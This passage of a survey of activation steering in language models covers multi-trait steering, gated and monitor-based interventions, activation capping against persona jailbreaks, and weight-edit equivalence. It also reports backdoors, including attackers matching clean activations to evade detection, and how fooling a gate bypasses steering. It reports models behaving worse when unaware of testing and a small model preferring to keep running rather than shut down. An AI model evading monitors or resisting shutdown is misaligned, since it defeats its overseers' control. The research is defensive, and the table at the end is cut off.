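Hewitt built this vector to behave strangely, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary vectors behave this way, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear. The brevity vector described earlier shortened a movie plot steadily as its strength rose. But a developer who has tested a vector at strengths of 2 and 4 can't assume that it is safe at 3, let alone at 8.

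### ORBIT: several traits at once

A developer may want answers that are both cautious and concise. The obvious approach is to add both vectors:

h → h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂

Adding steering vectors to combine their effects often fails. In another of Hewitt's experiments, two learned vectors each steered toward their own task, but their sum steered toward an unrelated third one. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) found that vectors for different traits in Llama 3.2 3B differed in length by a factor of up to 2.8 at one layer, so the longest could dominate the sum. The vectors were also not orthogonal. Those for a concise tone and an expert tone had a cosine of −0.45 at layer 14. If a developer scales both to length one and adds them, each reduces the shift along the other's direction by 45%. The casual and empathetic vectors had a cosine of 0.46, so after the same scaling each increases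 the shift along the other's direction by 46%.

ORBIT replaces the sum with a single rotation. It works as follows:

1. For each trait, take the average difference between contrasting examples as the main axis, b, and add a second axis for the largest remaining variation. Combine the axes of all the traits into one shared subspace, a small set of perpendicular directions.
2. For each new token, compute b·h for every trait. A negative value means that the activation points away from the trait, and the trait then gets a weight of g = −b·h. Otherwise g is zero.
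3. Add up the main axes, each multiplied by its g, and scale the result to length one. This gives the target direction t. If every g is zero, leave the token alone.
4. Split h into the part inside the shared subspace, h_in, and the rest. Turn h_in to point along t without changing its length:

h → ‖h_in‖ t + h_rest

If a token scores −2 for humor and −1 for empathy, the target leans twice as far toward humor as toward empathy. The rotated part keeps its length and stays perpendicular to the rest, so the whole activation also keeps its length. Ghasemi and colleagues can therefore apply the rotation twice in every layer, whereas vectors added at every layer accumulate and degrade the text.

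The rotation has no strength setting, so it lacks the continuous control that attracts many people to steering. It also has little effect when the activation barely extends into the shared subspace. The researchers therefore offer an optional boost, a small vector added after the rotation, and tune its size for each combination of traits. The boosted version gave the best results for one or two traits, but it no longer keeps the activation at exactly its original length.

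They tested every combination of up to three out of five tones, such as cautious or casual, and did the same for five deeper traits: deception, evil, humor, empathy and sycophancy. GPT-4o mini scored each answer from 0 to 10 for every trait it was supposed to show. With three targets at once, the average scores were:

| Model | Targets | No steering | Summed vectors | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
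| Llama 3.2 3B | Tones | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.79 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Traits | 1.92 | 2.33 | 3.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Tones | 5.21 | 5.62 | 5.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Traits | 1.79 | 1.84 | 3.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tones | 5.16 | 5.74 | 5.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Traits | 1.86 | 2.21 | 3.83 |

ORBIT has a clear lead on the deeper traits and almost none on tones. It can also improve the targets more evenly than summed vectors do. Ghasemi and colleagues computed a second measure that is positive only if every target improves. This measure was positive for ORBIT in all 18 combinations of model, benchmark and number of targets, but it was negative for summed vectors with three tones in all three models. With three tones in Llama 3.2 3B, however, ORBIT scored only 0.02.

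The best score for three traits is below 4 out of 10. With two traits in Llama 3.2 3B, ORBIT improved only 57% of the targets in individual answers. The gains in the main comparison may not come from rotation, because ORBIT acts throughout the model while summed vectors usually act at only a few layers. The researchers also didn't compare ORBIT with a prompt that asks for all three traits.

### From Golden Gate Claude to commercial use

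The best-known demonstration of steering is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic made available to the public for a day in May 2024. Anthropic's researchers had used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into millions of more interpretable features, to find a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. They then increased that feature's activation. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. At a high enough setting, it described itself as the bridge.

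Anthropic followed this in October 2024 with an evaluation of feature steering, using 29 features related to social bias in the same model, and called the results mixed. Moderate steering could change the model's biases without much loss of ability, but stronger steering made it less capable. The features also had effects that their labels did not predict. For example, turning up one that seemed to represent awareness of gender bias changed the model's age bias as well. A feature associated with neutrality reduced bias in all nine social categories tested.

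Researchers have since used steering in safety testing. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal representations associated with recognizing a test, to see whether the model behaved worse when it was less likely to notice that it was being tested. In some cases it did. Steering suited this work because the researchers needed the change only during the experiment, and steering leaves the weights unchanged.

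There is much less public evidence of steering in commercial products. The clearest sign of interest is Anthropic's short-lived plan to include steering vectors among Fable 5's hidden safeguards. CounterSteer includes full deployment instructions, but Russinovich's results come from tests, not a product in use. Golden Gate Claude showed that a company could publicly steer a large commercial model, but in the two and a half years since, there has been little published evidence of companies doing so routinely.

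### When nobody knows the direction

All of these methods depend on finding a usable direction. Finding one is easy for brevity, because anyone can write requests with and without "be brief", but much harder for a behavior the developer has never seen.

A backdoor is the extreme case. Someone trains a model to behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular phrase or date, appears in the text, and then to do something harmful. This is a practical danger for people who download models. More than 9,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has removed their refusal direction. Because their weights already differ from the originals, an added backdoor would be hard to notice.

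In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) used steering to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 such test models of up to 8 billion parameters. They needed a direction that a user could find without knowing the trigger, so they drew on probes that Anthropic researchers published in 2024. The researchers had built these probes from contrasting answers to general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and the probes could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Harabor and colleagues built a direction from six of these questions and steered along it.

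Steering with the direction used for detection worked no better than steering with random directions. No single steering vector disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. This suggests that a direction that detects a behavior well may be useless for preventing it, since detection only requires something that accompanies the behavior, while prevention requires something that causes it. The researchers also found that multiple-choice tests could miss the damage that steering did to written answers, so a user might believe that a broken model was intact.

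They then built a direction from the trigger itself, which worked better. Defenders of steering can fairly reply that the first experiment failed because it used the wrong direction, and that steering works once someone finds the right one. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues provide some support for this. They found steering vectors that made about 80% of the backdoored responses safe in models they knew contained backdoors.

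The reply is right about the arithmetic, but it doesn't help the person who downloaded the model and doesn't know the trigger. Anyone who knew the trigger could keep it out of the prompt. Knowing what the backdoor does may not be enough either. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knew what the backdoor made the model do and wanted to discover when. They trained steering vectors to produce the harmful behavior without the trigger, then examined the vectors for clues. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic models. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports a similar limit for a wider range of techniques. Some could detect that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

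An attacker can make the search even harder by training the backdoored model to match a clean model's activations on poisoned prompts, as *can we find whether models have been backdoored* did with some of its models. The closer the match, the less a method based on differences in activations can find. The match can't be perfect in every layer, because the backdoored model still has to produce the harmful output, but the defender has to find the layer where the activations differ.

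Weight editing doesn't easily avoid this problem. Steer2Edit begins with the same kind of contrasting examples, and a developer can't fine-tune a model on the correct response to a trigger that nobody has found. A defender who has the original model may be able to find the change by comparing that model with the altered one. Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons before and after fine-tuning and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviors.

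Steering can fail even when the developer has plenty of examples of a behavior. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) concludes that steering is unreliable when the model doesn't represent the behavior as a coherent direction. If "sycophancy" covers flattery, political agreement and backing down on facts, and the model handles each differently, averaging them may produce a direction that the model doesn't use. The developer would then need several vectors or a different method.

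## The case for intervening only when a monitor fires

Most requests to a deployed model need no correction. A refusal vector doesn't help a user who asks for a pancake recipe, and it may make the model refuse to give one. People who favor conditional intervention argue that an always-on change subjects every harmless request to its side effects in order to improve the responses to a few harmful ones. A gate, which is a test that determines when to intervene, should keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the side effects. It may also allow stronger steering, because a vector too disruptive for general use could be acceptable if it is applied only to harmful requests.

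Steering a model toward refusal on every prompt can make it refuse most harmless requests. Lee and colleagues measured this effect in seven open-weight models with 1.8 to 32 billion parameters. One of the 8-billion-parameter models, Hermes 2 Pro, refused 1.0% of harmless requests without steering and 91.8% with the refusal vector always on.

### Conditional activation steering: one check per prompt

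In 2024, Lee and colleagues introduced conditional activation steering (CAST), which adds the refusal vector αv only when the score |cos(h, c)| against a condition vector c passes the threshold θ.

To find c, the researchers contrasted 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with the same number of ordinary instructions, averaging the activations over every token of each prompt. They then searched for the layer and threshold that best separated the two sets, and for whether the monitor should fire above or below that threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, the best rule used layer 7 and fired when the score was below 0.048, because harmful prompts were closer to perpendicular to c than harmless ones.

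The check happens once, while the model reads the prompt, so it adds nothing to the work of generating each token. The researchers tested it on 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests. The table gives the percentage that each model refused, for four of the seven models:

| Model | Harmful, no steering | Harmful, always on | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, no steering | Harmless, always on | Harmless, CAST |
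|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| Zephyr Beta 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

The always-on versions would not be viable as commercial products. The gated versions behave much like Llama 2 13B, a model with ordinary safety training, which refused 88.4% of the same harmful requests and 3.0% of the harmless ones. The test was fairly easy, though, because the harmless requests were everyday instructions, with few of the borderline cases that cause trouble in practice, such as a nurse asking about lethal doses. The harmful training prompts were also modeled on the benchmark that supplied the harmful test prompts.

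Developers can combine conditions into rules, for example to refuse a request if it involves hate speech or asks for a legal opinion. They can also reverse a condition, so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions. This works best when the permitted topic is unlike the others. In tests, restricting a model to hate speech blocked other topics more reliably than restricting it to legal opinions, which overlap with many subjects.

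### Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering: a strength for every token

CAST is either on or off, and its one check sets the steering for the whole answer. It can't respond if an answer begins well and turns abusive halfway through. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replaced the switch with a probe that scores each token between 0 and 1. The method, DSAS, blends the original activation with the steered one, T(h), in proportion to the score g(h):

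h → (1 − g(h)) · h + g(h) · T(h)

If the steering method adds a vector, this becomes h → h + g(h)αv. A token that scores 0.05 receives 5% of the vector, and one that scores 0.9 receives 90%.

Each steered layer has its own probe, trained on only 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. To keep the probes from fitting noise, the researchers first reduced the activations to their five main axes of variation. They trained on each sentence's average activation because nobody had labeled which tokens made a sentence toxic. In use, the probes score single tokens, which is a somewhat different task from the one they were trained on.

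To compare methods fairly, the researchers gave all of them the same allowance for damage. Accuracy on MMLU could fall by at most 3%. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, could rise by at most 5% on Wikipedia sentences. Within those limits, they looked for the lowest toxicity score. These are the results for contrastive activation addition, with and without DSAS, and for CAST:

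| Model | No steering | Always on | CAST | With DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 11.5% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 11.1% | 9.8% |

DSAS beat always-on steering in all three models, and did so with two other steering methods as well. Its lead over CAST is less consistent. With those two other methods in Qwen 2.5 7B, DSAS left toxicity at 12.8% and 13.8%, both worse than CAST. A gate can also do worse than always-on steering, as CAST did in Gemma. CAST barely changed that model's perplexity or MMLU score, so its gate may have fired too seldom.

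In a milder demonstration, the researchers steered a model away from bananas, as a stand-in for toxic content. They first gave it the start of an unrelated story about an old man in a forest. Always-on steering turned the story into programming talk about a "User" class, while the gated versions continued the story even at twice the steering strength. When the prompt was about a monkey that loved bananas, gated steering removed the bananas, but one of the three gated continuations drifted into file names. Gating limits where steering does damage, but it doesn't make the steering itself less damaging.

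### GAPS: a gate for every dimension

Even when DSAS steers the right token, it shifts all of that token's activation, which in Llama 3.1 8B means 4,096 numbers. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, argue that most of this is wasted. Some entries carry no information about toxicity, and others already have values typical of harmless text. Their method adds two gates to each dimension d:

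h_d → h_d + α · g(h) · s_d · p_d(h_d) · v_d

Here g(h) is the token's score from CAST or DSAS, and s_d and p_d are each 0 or 1. If either is 0, dimension d is unchanged.

The researchers set the fixed gate, s_d, before deployment by measuring how often a toxic example has a higher value on each dimension than a non-toxic one. A dimension that doesn't separate the two kinds scores 50%. With 700 examples of each kind, s_d is 1 only if the score falls outside roughly 39% to 61%, a margin wide enough to rule out chance.

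The other gate, p_d, changes with the current token. The method fits one bell curve to the dimension's values in toxic text and another to its values in non-toxic text, and p_d is 1 if the current value is more probable under the toxic curve. For example, if the curves have equal widths and are centered at 2 for toxic text and 0 for non-toxic text, the method steers a value of 1.4 because it is closer to the toxic center, and leaves a value of 0.6 alone.

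Fereidouni and colleagues used the same limits on damage as the DSAS study, except that they tracked the probability of the correct MMLU answer instead of accuracy. Within those limits, the percentage of toxic continuations was:

| Model | No steering | CAST | CAST + GAPS | DSAS | DSAS + GAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.52 | 3.70 | 2.14 | 3.52 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 6.42 | 3.56 | 2.12 | 4.06 | 2.32 |

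Most of the gain came from the changing gate, which identifies the dimensions expressing toxicity at that moment, rather than from knowing which dimensions can express it. At equal toxicity, both CAST and DSAS had lower perplexity than always-on steering in both models, but in Qwen 3 all the methods, including always-on steering, had similar MMLU scores over most of the range. The 0.48% is the best result from a sweep of steering strengths, so a developer who has to fix the strength in advance should expect a worse result.

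### Is it the gate, or just less steering?

Any gate reduces the total amount of steering, and that alone could preserve the quality of the text. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a gate that decided at random whether to steer each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering a random half of the tokens kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity. Fear and sadness were harder to induce, and the random gate had to steer about 70% of tokens to keep three quarters of the effect. If a study compares a monitor-based gate only with always-on steering, a random gate could therefore have produced some of the benefit it attributes to the monitor.

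The same group then compared gates that steered equal numbers of tokens. In *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity while it answered ordinary instructions. Steering every token raised the perplexity of its answers from 23.0 to 41.2. Steering a random half of the tokens raised it to 30.2, while steering the half furthest from the desired behavior raised it only to 24.5.

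Their best gate also had a memory. It computed the gap e_t between the desired and current values along the steering direction, kept a running average ē_t of recent gaps, and steered token t with probability

p_t = p₀ + κ₁e_t + κ₂ē_t

limited to between 0 and 1, where the constants control how often the gate fires overall and how strongly it reacts. One stray word raises the probability briefly, while a long drift keeps it high. With half the tokens steered, perplexity was 23.9, almost the same as without steering.

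Choosing tokens well also made the steering more effective. When only a small share of tokens could be steered, the two informed gates changed the behavior two to three times as much as the random one. The difference shrank as the share grew, so the case for an elaborate gate is strongest when a developer can steer only a small share of tokens.

### Activation capping along the Assistant Axis

Activation capping uses a single direction both to detect when to intervene and to steer the model, whereas the gates described so far use a detector to control a separate intervention. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed activation capping in *The Assistant Axis* to stop chat models from slipping out of their usual helpful character. In simulated conversations, the models stayed in character while helping with code but drifted when users confided emotional problems or pressed them about their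 own nature.

**Building the axis.** The researchers drew up a list of 275 roles, from editor and jester to oracle and ghost. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under five different instructions to play the part, which made 1,200 answers per role. A second model checked whether each answer really was in character. The researchers averaged the activations over the answers that passed, which gave a vector for each role, and did the same for answers the model gave as its normal self. The axis is the difference:

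v = average as the normal assistant − average across the roles

Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lie near the assistant end, and ghosts, bards and leviathans lie near the other. The researchers also looked for the direction along which the role vectors differ most, without specifying which end was the assistant, and found one close to this direction in all three of their models.

**The rule.** Capping changes an activation only if it extends too little in the assistant direction:

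h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The brackets denote the dot product, v has length one, and τ is the cap, which is a minimum despite its name. Suppose τ is 5. If a token's dot product is 7, then 7 − 5 = 2, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. If it is 3, then 3 − 5 = −2, so the rule adds 2v and the dot product becomes 5. The shortfall determines the size of the change, so the developer has no separate strength to tune.

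To choose the cap, Lu and colleagues measured the dot product in 912,000 answers, some from the model playing various roles and some from the normal assistant. They tried caps at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between preventing harm and preserving ability, and it is near the average for the normal assistant.

Capping probably makes many small corrections to ordinary text, as well as a few large ones to text that has drifted from the assistant's normal behavior. If a normal assistant's values are spread evenly around their average, a cap at that average will affect about half of them. This complicates the claim by Anthropic, which employs some of the researchers, in its summary of the work that the method leaves most behavior untouched.

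Capping one layer had too little effect. The researchers tried blocks of neighboring layers of different widths and depths. The best block was layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, both starting well past the middle.

**The test.** The researchers used 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by giving it a role, such as an extremist or a cyberbully, and then asking for something harmful. They measured ability with four benchmarks, covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% in both models with no overall loss on the benchmarks, and a few scores rose slightly. (Anthropic's summary puts the reduction at roughly 50%.)

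Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models in the study. If harmful responses fall by 60% from those rates, between a quarter and just over a third of the attempts still succeed.

Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the cap using these same jailbreaks and benchmarks. Picking the best of many settings on a test makes the result look better than it would on new prompts. They then replayed several long conversations with the chosen settings. In one, Llama's replies had gradually come to encourage a distressed user's withdrawal from life. With capping, its replies treated the messages as signs of serious distress and suggested talking to other people. These results are encouraging, but they come from only a few conversations, and a language model played the user in most of them.

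The four benchmarks also don't test fiction writing, the ability that capping seems most likely to damage. Lu and colleagues found that requests for a particular authorial voice, such as a rougher and more ironic one, pull a model away from its assistant character. A novelist may want that shift, and a cap could make the model's stories blander without lowering any benchmark score. The axis also doesn't measure how harmful a character is. Angels and demons lie about equally far from the assistant, so capping pulls both back.

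### Rare requests and mistaken interventions

Researchers usually test gates on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. In deployment, harmful ones may be very rare, and then most alarms are false. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), which deals with detectors of AI-made images and video, gives the standard formula. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of those that the gate detects and f the share of harmless requests that set it off, then

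share of alarms that are correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

In the earlier example, one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor flags 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. The share of flagged requests that are actually harmful is therefore 0.000095 / (0.000095 + 0.009999), or 0.94%, so 99.06% of interventions are mistaken.

An always-on change does even worse by this measure, because 99.99% of its interventions fall on harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it affects all 999,900 harmless ones, while the gate affects only 9,999 of them. So the gate leaves 99% of harmless requests alone, even though nearly all the requests it fires on are harmless.

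The share of mistaken interventions depends heavily on both the false-alarm rate and how common harmful requests are. With detection still at 95%, it is:

| False-alarm rate | 1 harmful request in 10,000 | 1 harmful request in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.1% | 51.0% |
| 0.1% | 91.3% | 9.4% |
| 0.01% | 51.3% | 1.0% |

A developer can move toward the right-hand column by running the gate only where harmful requests are concentrated, such as when an AI agent is about to transfer money. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends this for fraud detection and notes that the acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. A confirmation call before a large transfer is a minor nuisance, but blocking routine calls is more disruptive. By the same reasoning, a developer can tolerate far more mistaken nudges from a weak steering vector than mistaken refusals.

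GAPS has this problem because its changing gate treats toxic and non-toxic text as equally likely beforehand. Fereidouni and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who expects mostly harmless text could make the gate more conservative. In the example with bell curves centered at 2 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, the method steers any value above 1. If only one text in 10,000 were toxic, the threshold would have to rise to about 5.6, far above what is typical even of toxic text. In practice, the token's own score has already filtered out much of the harmless text, so the right threshold lies somewhere between 1 and 5.6.

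Another remedy is to check again before acting. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, tried this on a very small model that had to choose between accepting a shutdown and continuing to run. If a detector fired and the model preferred to continue, the procedure tested five steering strengths, from weakest to strongest, and used the first that changed the answer without making the model less likely to give a valid answer. If none did, it kept the original answer.

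On 96 shutdown scenarios and 96 unrelated ones, the detector caught 75% of the shutdowns, and 90% of its alarms were correct. That precision depends on the even split between shutdown and unrelated scenarios. With the same false alarm rate of 8.3% (8 of 96) but only one shutdown scenario in 10,000, about one alarm in 1,100 would be correct. With the second check, none of the eight false alarms changed an answer. But the whole procedure corrected the model in only two held-out scenarios, and in each of those only when the two options appeared in one particular order. It also requires specifying the right answer in advance, which is possible with two labeled options but much harder when the model writes freely.

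Suppose an alarm required both the first gate and a second one to fire, and the two had the same error rates but independent errors. With one harmful request in 10,000, about 47% of alarms would be correct, but together the gates would catch only 90% of harmful requests. Real gates that read the same activations are likely to share some errors, so the gain would be smaller.

### The gate as a new point of failure

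Critics of conditional intervention object that the gate adds another way to fail. An always-on vector fails when it doesn't have the intended effect, but a gated vector also fails when the gate misses a harmful request. If the vector works on 90% of harmful requests and the gate detects 95% of them, the combination works on about 86%.

Six of the seven models Lee and colleagues tested refused fewer harmful requests with conditional steering (CAST) than with always-on steering. In Hermes 2 Pro, the difference was almost 15 percentage points. When the monitor misses a request, the failure is hard to notice because the model's output is the same as it would be with no safeguard. An attacker who can fool the monitor also doesn't have to overcome the steering vector.

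Calibration is another weak point. For harmful prompts, the useful threshold was between 0.4 and 0.6 in Zephyr but between 0 and 0.1 in Hermes 2 Pro. A company that updates its model can't assume that the old threshold still works, and it won't get an error message if the threshold is wrong.

Defenders reply that when the monitor misses a request, the model only behaves as it ordinarily would, which may be good enough. Qwen 1.5 32B refused 81% of the harmful requests without any steering. The reply is convincing when the model has had thorough safety training, but much less so for Hermes 2 Pro, which refused only 19% without steering.

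Designers can also make the gate fail toward more steering. If a DSAS probe can't distinguish toxic from neutral text, its scores stay near 0.5, and every token gets about half the vector. This amounts to a weaker form of always-on steering, with the usual side effects but no gap in protection. The design doesn't help when the probe is confidently wrong, which could happen with a kind of abuse missing from its 32 training sentences.

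A monitor is more useful the more harm the intervention does on requests that don't need it. Making a model refuse does great harm when the request is harmless, so even a mediocre monitor is better than none. If every user of a product wants shorter answers, no requests need protecting, and a monitor would only risk leaving some answers too long.

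## How far the three methods are the same operation

A weight edit and a steering vector are stored differently, but the later layers of a model receive only the resulting activations. If an edited matrix and a line of serving code produce the same activations, the model gives the same answers, so the choice of method is partly a choice of how to implement the same change. The methods are exactly equivalent when a developer removes a direction from the activations, but not when the intervention has a threshold. Most methods fall between these two cases.

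### Folding a removal into the weights

Suppose a developer wants a model to stop giving clipped answers, and has a brevity direction d of length one. Steering can remove that direction from the activations:

h → h − d(dᵀh)

Here dᵀh is another way of writing the dot product d·h.

Each block ends by multiplying an internal vector z by a matrix W and adding the result, Wz, to the residual stream. Removing d from that result gives

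Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − ddᵀW)z

The matrix in brackets doesn't depend on the text, so the developer can compute it once, store it in place of W and delete the steering code. Glass and colleagues apply the change to every matrix that writes to the residual stream: the table of starting vectors for tokens and the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward blocks. The edited model then can't write along d, so its residual stream is the same as if the steering code had removed d after every block.

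Suppose each activation has two numbers and the first measures brevity, so that d = (1, 0), and let W have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). For z = (1, 2), the block outputs Wz = (4, 7), and removing brevity from that output leaves (0, 7). To build the removal into the weights, the developer subtracts ddᵀW, which has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 0), from W. The edited matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 3), and it maps z directly to (0, 7). For z = (3, 1), both approaches give (0, 6).

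Steering matches weight editing exactly only if it removes d completely after every block. A developer who removes d only at layer 20 can't get the same result by editing the matrices below it, because layers 2 to 19 would then also read altered activations. If the code instead halves the component along d in the whole residual stream after every block, it halves an early contribution again after each later block, whereas editing a matrix halves that matrix's contribution only once.

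### Why a constant addition needs a bias term

Ordinary steering adds the same vector whatever the activation is. If it adds 5 to brevity, the two outputs in the example change from (4, 7) to (9, 7) and from (7, 6) to (12, 6). To get the same effect by editing W, the developer would need a change to the matrix that adds 5 to brevity for every possible z.

No change to the matrix W can add the same nonzero vector to the output for every input, because a matrix's output scales with its input. For example, adding 1 and 2 to the first row contributes 1·1 + 2·2 = 5 for z = (1, 2) and 1·3 + 2·1 = 5 for z = (3, 1), but it contributes 10 for (2, 4), −5 for (−1, −2) and nothing for (0, 0). A bias term b, a stored vector that the model adds after the multiplication to give Wz + b, reproduces the steering exactly when b = (5, 0).

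Some models have no bias terms in these places, and adding them means changing the model's architecture as well as its numbers. Editing the existing weights can partly substitute for a bias term. If the second entry of z were always close to 2, adding 2.5 to the second number in the first row would add about 5 to brevity every time.

Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found that training can arrive at this trick without anyone designing it. Syed trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model without bias terms that tends to repeat itself until it runs out of tokens. The training used the model's own correct answers to mathematics problems and changed only the weights with the largest gradients. In an edit of 1,398 weights, 64% multiplied one of four activations in the first three layers. These four activations hardly varied, and one averaged −2.69 with a standard deviation of 0.07.

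Syed then trained only the weights attached to those four activations and tried to replace the resulting edit with three fixed steering vectors, one per layer. On 96 problems, the unedited model scored 11.5%, the edited model 42.7% and the steered model 45.8%. The edited model finished its reasoning on 69 problems and the steered model on 57, so the match was imperfect, but it was close enough to show that a weight edit can be effectively the same as a constant steering vector.

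### Small changes, and where they diverge

Fine-tuning usually changes many matrices at once, and no simple steering rule reproduces all of that. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out how close steering can come. In most current models, a feed-forward block computes

output = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

The matrices W_g and W_u each multiply the activation h, φ is a fixed function, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and W_d maps the result to the residual stream.

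Steering h by a small Δh before the block changes W_g h by W_g Δh, and fine-tuning W_g changes it by (ΔW_g)h. Both changes carry through the rest of the calculation in the same way, and the same holds for W_u. But fine-tuning can also change W_d, which adds a term (ΔW_d)m with no counterpart in steering before the block. Steering after the block can add this term directly.

The equivalence is first-order, so it ignores terms that depend on the square of the change. Halving a small change cuts the error to about a quarter, but when the change is large, the ignored terms can be larger than the first-order ones.

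Adila and colleagues recommend steering "post-block", meaning after the whole layer, once the feed-forward output has joined the residual stream. In a Llama 3.2 model, the feed-forward output accounted for only 40% to 70% of the size of each layer's output. Steering the feed-forward output alone misses the effects of fine-tuning on attention and on the contributions of earlier layers.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* compares steering with full fine-tuning on six benchmarks, mostly of reasoning, in four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On average, steering came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training about 0.04% as many parameters. The paper's conference abstract gives a wider gap of 0.4% to 1.5%. LoRA, which trained about ten times as many parameters as steering, did worse than steering in the two smallest models but better in Qwen 3 4B.

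In this result, a small trained network after every layer computes what to add from h, so the steering depends on the input, as the effect of a weight change does. When the researchers trained one fixed vector per layer instead, the average gap to full fine-tuning was between 1.7 and 4.7 points. A rank-one version needed few extra parameters and did better than the fixed vectors in three of the four models. The near-equivalence is therefore much stronger for input-dependent steering than for fixed vectors. Because the method steers at every layer, the experiments don't separate the benefit of the steering position from the benefit of steering at every layer.

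Even when steering depends on the input, it and fine-tuning can each make changes that the other can't. For example, a layer might output x + F(x), where F(x) equals x for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. Fine-tuning the output of F can change the response to positive inputs but not to negative ones, because for those the layer outputs only x, which bypasses the weights. Steering that multiplies the layer's output scales both responses by the same factor. A developer who uses both methods can set the two responses independently.

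This suggests training both together. At first the combination barely helped, because the two parts learned the same directions. Adila and colleagues then restricted the steering part to directions perpendicular to those of the weight change, and report gains of up to 3.8% over either method alone. That figure matches the result on BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, where the combination scored 88.5% in Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 84.7% for LoRA and 86.2% for steering. A larger LoRA, with slightly more trained parameters than the combination, scored 88.4% on the same test. Over nine such comparisons, the combination beat the larger LoRA five times, by at most 0.6 points, and lost once by 5 points. The theory is sound, but so far it has given developers little practical benefit.

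### Preference and utility

If the methods are close relatives, they should also fail in similar ways. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put fine-tuning of a single matrix, LoRA and steering into one formula:

output = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

Steering changes only the bias, LoRA changes only W, and fine-tuning can change both. The numbers m₁ and m₂ set the strength of these changes. A developer who keeps ΔW separate from W can adjust the strength of a weight edit, just as with a steering vector.

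The researchers measured two effects of increasing the strength. *Preference* is the model's leaning towards the target concept, and *utility* is its ability to give a coherent and relevant answer of any kind. They took pairs of matched answers, such as a positive and a negative review of the same restaurant, with probabilities P₊ and P₋, and defined

preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

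Suppose a model gives the positive review a probability of 6% and the negative one 2%. (Real probabilities for whole reviews are far smaller.) Strong steering changes these to 1.8% and 0.2%. The odds favoring the positive review rise from 3:1 to 9:1, but the total probability of writing either review falls from 8% to 2%. The steering shifted the preference toward the positive review but also damaged the writing, so someone who counted only positive reviews in the output would wrongly conclude that it had backfired.

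In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all three methods produced curves of similar shape. Preference rose in a straight line at low strengths, then bent and leveled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. Xu and colleagues argue that this happens because a model learns in training to process only activations from a certain region of the space, and a large enough push in any direction, whether from a vector or a matrix, moves activations out of that region.

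The equations fit the preference and utility curves closely, but this is weak support for the explanation because the preference equation has nine adjustable parameters, enough to fit many smooth curves. The utility measure is also flawed. It counts only the two reference answers, so a model that switches to a third, equally good answer appears to have lost utility.

The comparison of finished methods bears more directly on packaging. Xu and colleagues designed a training objective, SPLIT, that rewards preference while protecting utility, and used it to train all three kinds of change. A judge model then scored answers from 0 to 2 on a combination of target concept, instruction following and fluency:

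| Change | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.47 |
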